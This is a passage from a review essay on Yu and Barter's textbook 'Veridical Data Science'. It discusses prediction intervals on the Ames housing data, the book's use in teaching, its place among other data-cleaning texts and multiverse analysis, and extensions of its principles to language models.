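Agarwal and colleagues prove that a modified version of their method, itself a form of conformal prediction, reaches the target coverage if the data are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information and a new case is no different in kind from the old ones. The proof does not apply to the version they tested. They also chose datasets without missing values and left the cleaning choices for future work, so the results don't test the feature that most distinguishes the book's intervals from other methods.

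In *CLEAR*, Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025) reintroduced the cleaning choices and repeated the Ames project with 438 cleaned versions of the data. They also addressed a source of uncertainty that PCS intervals don't model. Two homes with identical records can sell for different prices, perhaps because one buyer was in a hurry. All the fits could predict the same price for such homes and still be wrong about both sales. CLEAR estimates this noise separately from the variation among fits and gives each its own stretching factor. The researchers, again including Yu, compared it with calibrated PCS intervals and with a conformal method that predicts a low and a high price directly.

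| Features used | Method | Average width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | PCS intervals | $57,594 | 89% |
| All | Conformal method | $62,398 | 88% |
| All | CLEAR | $55,910 | 88% |
| Best two | PCS intervals | $107,880 | 87% |
| Best two | Conformal method | $104,741 | 90% |
| Best two | CLEAR | $95,177 | 89% |

With all the features, modeling the noise made the intervals only $1,684 narrower. CLEAR multiplied the disagreement among fits by about 1.9, close to the book's 2.04, and gave the noise little weight. With only two features, much of what determines a price is missing from the data, and noise dominates. CLEAR's intervals were then $12,703 narrower than the PCS intervals and covered slightly more homes. The book's single factor therefore works well for the detailed Ames records, but it is a poorer substitute for a model of the noise when records are less detailed.

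### Agreement among fits as evidence

The 1,680 fits are not independent, because they all use the same homes and the same assessor's records. A mistake in how the assessor measured living area would affect every one of them. Their agreement shows only that the result doesn't depend on the choices Yu and Barter varied.

The Ames list leaves out a good deal, including neural networks and the boosted trees that Agarwal and colleagues had among their candidates. Keeping the best 10 percent of fits is also a judgment call, and readers test the effect of changing that rule in one of the chapter's exercises.

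Yu and Barter anticipate this objection in *Conclusion*. They name several sources of uncertainty that the book does not test, such as the choice of analyst or of software package for the same algorithm, and concede that deciding which to investigate is a judgment call. They aim to make a reasonable effort, since nobody could investigate them all.

This is a fair answer, but readers can't tell from it how much a particular check has missed. For predictions, analysts can partly remedy this by comparing the intervals with actual prices. The low coverage at Ames revealed the missing uncertainty even though nobody had identified its causes, and calibration corrected for it on average. Analysts can't do this when there is no known answer to compare with, as with the food groups in the nutrition project.

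Even for predictions, the correction depends on the homes used to make it. Yu and Barter wanted to predict prices in 2011, but every home in the data, including the held-back ones, sold between 2006 and 2010. If the Ames market changed in 2011, new sales would no longer be exchangeable with the old ones, and neither the 88 percent coverage nor the proof in *PCS-UQ* would apply to them. A direct test would compare the intervals with sales from 2011, which the dataset does not contain.

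## Reception and place in teaching

Most public comment on the book is about teaching with it rather than about calculations like those for the Ames homes. Formal reviews are rare, but Yuval and Yoav Benjamini reviewed it in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. Yu calls their review "very positive." Yu and Barter thank both reviewers in the book's acknowledgments, Yuval as a former teaching assistant in STAT 215A and Yoav for reading portions of the book.

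They also thank Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, for reading portions. *Statistical Workflow*, an article on Gelman's website, cites the book without reviewing it. The article uses Yu and her coauthors' term "veridical data science" for the general problem of combining data, subject knowledge, mathematical models and computation. It describes fitting these practical steps into a general theoretical framework as "an ongoing challenge."

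Ruobin Gong, a statistician at Rutgers University, praised the book in more detail, writing as a teacher who had tried it with a class. She isn't named in the book's acknowledgments, but she has since appeared on a panel with Yu, so she isn't a detached critic either.

### In the classroom

In fall 2024 Gong taught regression and time series to master's students in data science. The two textbooks on the syllabus were more than 20 years old. She and Matteo Bonvini, who taught the other section, added Yu and Barter's book as a third reading and as a guide to a written project that ended in a prediction contest. Gong liked that the book teaches humility and covers the work before and after fitting a model, which can take a single line of code in R. She thinks courses neglect data cleaning because nobody has a neat mathematical theory of how cleaning decisions affect a result.

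Gong calls the experiment a great success, citing student feedback and emails. But the students praised the open-ended project with real data, and they were also competing for local chocolates, so another book might have worked as well with the same project. Gong doesn't compare the students' analyses with those of earlier classes, so her account shows that they enjoyed the work but not that they became better analysts. A contest also rewards accuracy alone, so a student can win with a model that fails when someone changes one cleaning decision. The written project therefore has to teach stability.

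Berkeley taught the framework before the book came out. *About STAT 215A* (Yu, 2022) described the three principles as the course's overarching theme. *STAT 215A Fall 2023* (Yu Group, 2023) gives the following year's schedule, in which the fourth lecture covered reality checks and stability for principal component analysis. Students had three weeks for their first lab, which used data from PECARN, the network of children's emergency departments that the head injury data came from. Aaron Kornblith of the University of California, San Francisco, gave a guest lecture on data collection in pediatric emergency care, in line with the book's advice to learn about data collection from someone who knows the setting.

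According to Gong, Yu has since used the full framework in STAT 214, a capstone course for master's students, and Andrew Bray has adapted it for Stat 20, an introductory undergraduate course. Other teachers use less of it. *Reproducible Data Science*, a chapter of course notes for spring 2026, summarizes the book's second chapter, including the six stages and the three principles. The rest of *Reproducible Data Science* covers how to use Quarto, a program that combines text, code and results in one document, and how to record which software versions a project needs. Both practices support computability by helping another person rerun the analysis. The summary defines stability but doesn't take students through a stability check.

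Gong, Bonvini, Bray and Yu discussed their courses at a statistics conference in Nashville in August 2025. *Veridical Data Science Education* (2025), the American Statistical Association's announcement of the session, praised the framework as a more comprehensive and realistic picture of what a good data scientist needs. The organizers wrote this to make the case for holding the session, so it is not a review.

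The *Journal of Statistics and Data Science Education* published an interview with the four in April 2026. According to CITRIS, a University of California research center, Yu said in the interview that the key goal was to teach "a way of doing data science, which is holistic." In *Veridical Data Science and the Data Science Life Cycle in Action*, the journal's editor, Sanchez (2026), concluded from the discussion that traditional statistics doesn't fully account for the uncertainty created by analysts' choices. This repeats the book's argument but isn't independent support for it, since Yu was one of the speakers. The panelists also discussed language models. In *Data Science in the Classroom*, Gong (2026) describes the help these models give as becoming indispensable.

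The book's exercises range from conceptual questions to coding and longer projects. The R and Python code lets a class repeat the case studies in either language, and students can learn a lot by changing the code. For example, a teacher could ask them to remove the unexplained years before 2007 from the organ donation data and see how much of Croatia's rise remains, a question the book doesn't answer.

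### Other textbooks on cleaning

In the preface, Yu and Barter claim that few texts treat data cleaning in detail. That may be true of older statistics textbooks, but at least two books from 2023 cover it in detail. *Learning Data Science*, by Sam Lau, Joseph Gonzalez and Deborah Nolan, grew out of a different Berkeley course. It has separate chapters on wrangling files and tables, which means getting data into usable form. In a long case study, Lau, Gonzalez and Nolan clean readings from cheap household air sensors and compare them with readings from official monitors nearby. Students can therefore check their results against an outside measurement, which they can't do in the organ donation project.

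Rohan Alexander of the University of Toronto also devotes a chapter to cleaning in *Telling Stories with Data*. He tells readers to keep the original data, plan what the finished dataset should look like and write automatic tests for it, such as one that reports an error if anyone's age is negative. These tests catch mistakes, including ones that appear when somebody updates the data later. They don't help with Peru's missing donor counts, because both plausible replacements would pass.

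Yu and Barter are most original in making it routine to prepare the data in every reasonable way, rerun the analysis on each version and include the differences in the final answer. Lau, Gonzalez and Nolan discuss how cleaning decisions can affect an analysis, and Alexander insists on documenting them, but neither book makes this further step routine. A teacher whose students mainly need to learn to handle messy files may prefer one of these two books, which also print their code in the text. Yu and Barter's book is the better choice for showing students that two careful people can clean the same file differently.

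### Stability checks and the multiverse

Social scientists developed a similar idea independently. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the defensible ways to prepare a dataset, run the same analysis on every combination and report all the results. Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Andrew Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel introduced the term in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). They reexamined a study that had linked women's religious and political attitudes to their menstrual cycles. The original researchers had made many choices, such as how to estimate a woman's fertile days and whether to count a woman who was dating as single. The results were statistically significant under some combinations of choices but not under many others.

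The 336 cleaned versions of the Ames data form a multiverse, though Yu and Barter do not call them one. The book's main addition to existing multiverse analysis is predictability screening, since analysts using that method usually treat every defensible version as equally credible. Yu and Barter also vary the algorithm, resample the data and, for numerical predictions, build intervals that they can check against actual outcomes.

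Screening models by predictive accuracy works well when the goal is prediction, but it can mislead when the goal is to find a cause. Suppose researchers want to know how much smoking raises the risk of death. A model that includes whether each person has a lung tumor will predict deaths better than one that leaves it out, but it will understate the harm of smoking because it attributes to the tumor some of the deaths that smoking caused. Screening would keep this misleading model. The 73 teams in the immigration experiment were also estimating an effect, so Yu and Barter's screening would not have identified the teams with the right answer.

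Multiverse methods are better developed for such questions. In specification curve analysis, a closely related method, researchers sort the estimates by size and can test whether the whole set would be surprising if there were no effect. The book has no equivalent test because it leaves out hypothesis tests.

### What the book leaves out

Yu and Barter also leave out confidence intervals and methods for establishing causes. According to the summary in *Reproducible Data Science*, they emphasize prediction while acknowledging that inference is important in many fields. This fits their doubts about the probability models behind standard tests and intervals. But students will see p-values and confidence intervals in almost any scientific journal, and they can't criticize them without knowing how they work. Lau, Gonzalez and Nolan teach both, and Alexander has a chapter on finding causes in observational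 data. At Rutgers, Gong and Bonvini used Yu and Barter's book alongside other textbooks, which is a sensible way to cover what it omits.

*Veridical Data Science* gives little attention to ethics, fairness and privacy, although its subtitle includes the word "responsible". The facial recognition example concerns fairness, but Yu and Barter treat it as a failure of predictability that better testing could have caught. Better testing doesn't solve every fairness problem. If discrimination has kept house prices low in one part of a city, a model can predict those prices accurately and stably, and a lender who relies on it may prolong the discrimination.

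Privacy can also conflict with the openness the book recommends. A hospital, for example, can't publish its patients' records for outsiders to reanalyze. Alexander's book is more useful here because it discusses how to share data without exposing the people in them.

### Beyond random forests

The book's algorithms end with the random forest, so a machine learning course in 2026 would need a second text. That text would have to cover boosted trees, which are often the strongest choice for tables like the Ames data, and neural networks, including how they learn and how language models generate text. Students would also need to learn how to adapt and evaluate models that others have trained.

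That last task changes how the three principles work. Yu and Barter could retrain the Ames fits repeatedly on a laptop. Nobody can do that with a large language model, and most users don't know how its developers cleaned the training data. *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models*, which Yu coauthored, describes these early stages as opaque. It suggests replacing some reality checks with well-vetted medical simulations. The simulations would also need checking, since a model could do well on simulated patients and badly on real ones.

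Other researchers have extended the framework to spatial data, networks and reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from the results of its own actions. *Next Waves in Veridical Network Embedding* (2021), by Owen Ward, Tian Zheng and two colleagues, applies it to methods that represent each member of a network as a set of coordinates. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), by Anna Trella and colleagues, uses it to develop an algorithm that decides when to send people messages encouraging them to brush their teeth. Such an algorithm influences the data it later learns from, so held-back old records can't show how it would have performed. The team therefore tested candidate algorithms in simulated environments.

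Yu's group has applied the framework in medicine. Yu reports that experiments confirmed four of five recommendations from a search for genetic drivers of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a heart disease. In another project, a test for prostate cancer used half as many genes and had an AUC of 80 percent, compared with 60 percent for the standard PSA blood test. The results are encouraging, but five recommendations are few, and beating an older test doesn't show how much the framework contributed. Measuring its contribution would require a comparison with a team using ordinary methods on the same data.

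Zheng, whom Yu and Barter also thank for reading portions of the book, has gone furthest in adapting the framework for teaching about language models. *Probing the Stochastic Machine* (Zheng, 2026) gives four classroom examples. In the simplest, students ask a chatbot for a short joke about dogs, then ask again in a new conversation. The answers differ because the model draws each one from a range of possible responses. Students can then do a basic stability check by replacing "joke" with "funny story" to see how a small change in wording affects the answer.

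In an exercise on predictability for introductory statistics courses, students repeatedly ask a model for 30 random digits and count the results. Some digits, such as 7, come up too often, and the model tends to avoid repeats. A single list may not look suspicious, but together the lists show that the digits aren't random. The example is well chosen because students know the correct distribution and can compare their counts with it using an ordinary statistical test, one of the tools the book leaves out.

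Zheng interprets computability in the book as largely a matter of reproducible code and argues that it covers more for language models. Users need to know, for instance, that a model can take in only a limited amount of text and may lose the beginning of a long conversation, and that it may give too little weight to the middle of a long document. A student who knows this can respond to an odd result by testing whether moving a paragraph changes the answer, instead of dismissing the result as bad reasoning.

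The exercise for graduate students most resembles the book's case studies. Students have a language model carry out a complete analysis, from loading the data to writing the report, and repeat it with different prompts or data splits. They then trace how these differences affect the conclusions. Rewolinski and Yu compared human analysts in a similar way, using the head injury data. Zheng presents the exercises as illustrations and doesn't report results from using them in class.

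The remaining example, for law students, shows a weakness of relying on stability. Some legal scholars have proposed using language models to determine the ordinary meaning of a contract or statute. Critics reply that the answers change with the prompt and the model, and that a model estimates which words are likely given its training text, not what a legal term means. Students can detect the first problem by rewording the question, but not the second, since a model could give the same wrong answer every time. To detect that, they would need evidence from outside the model, such as how people used the word at the time.
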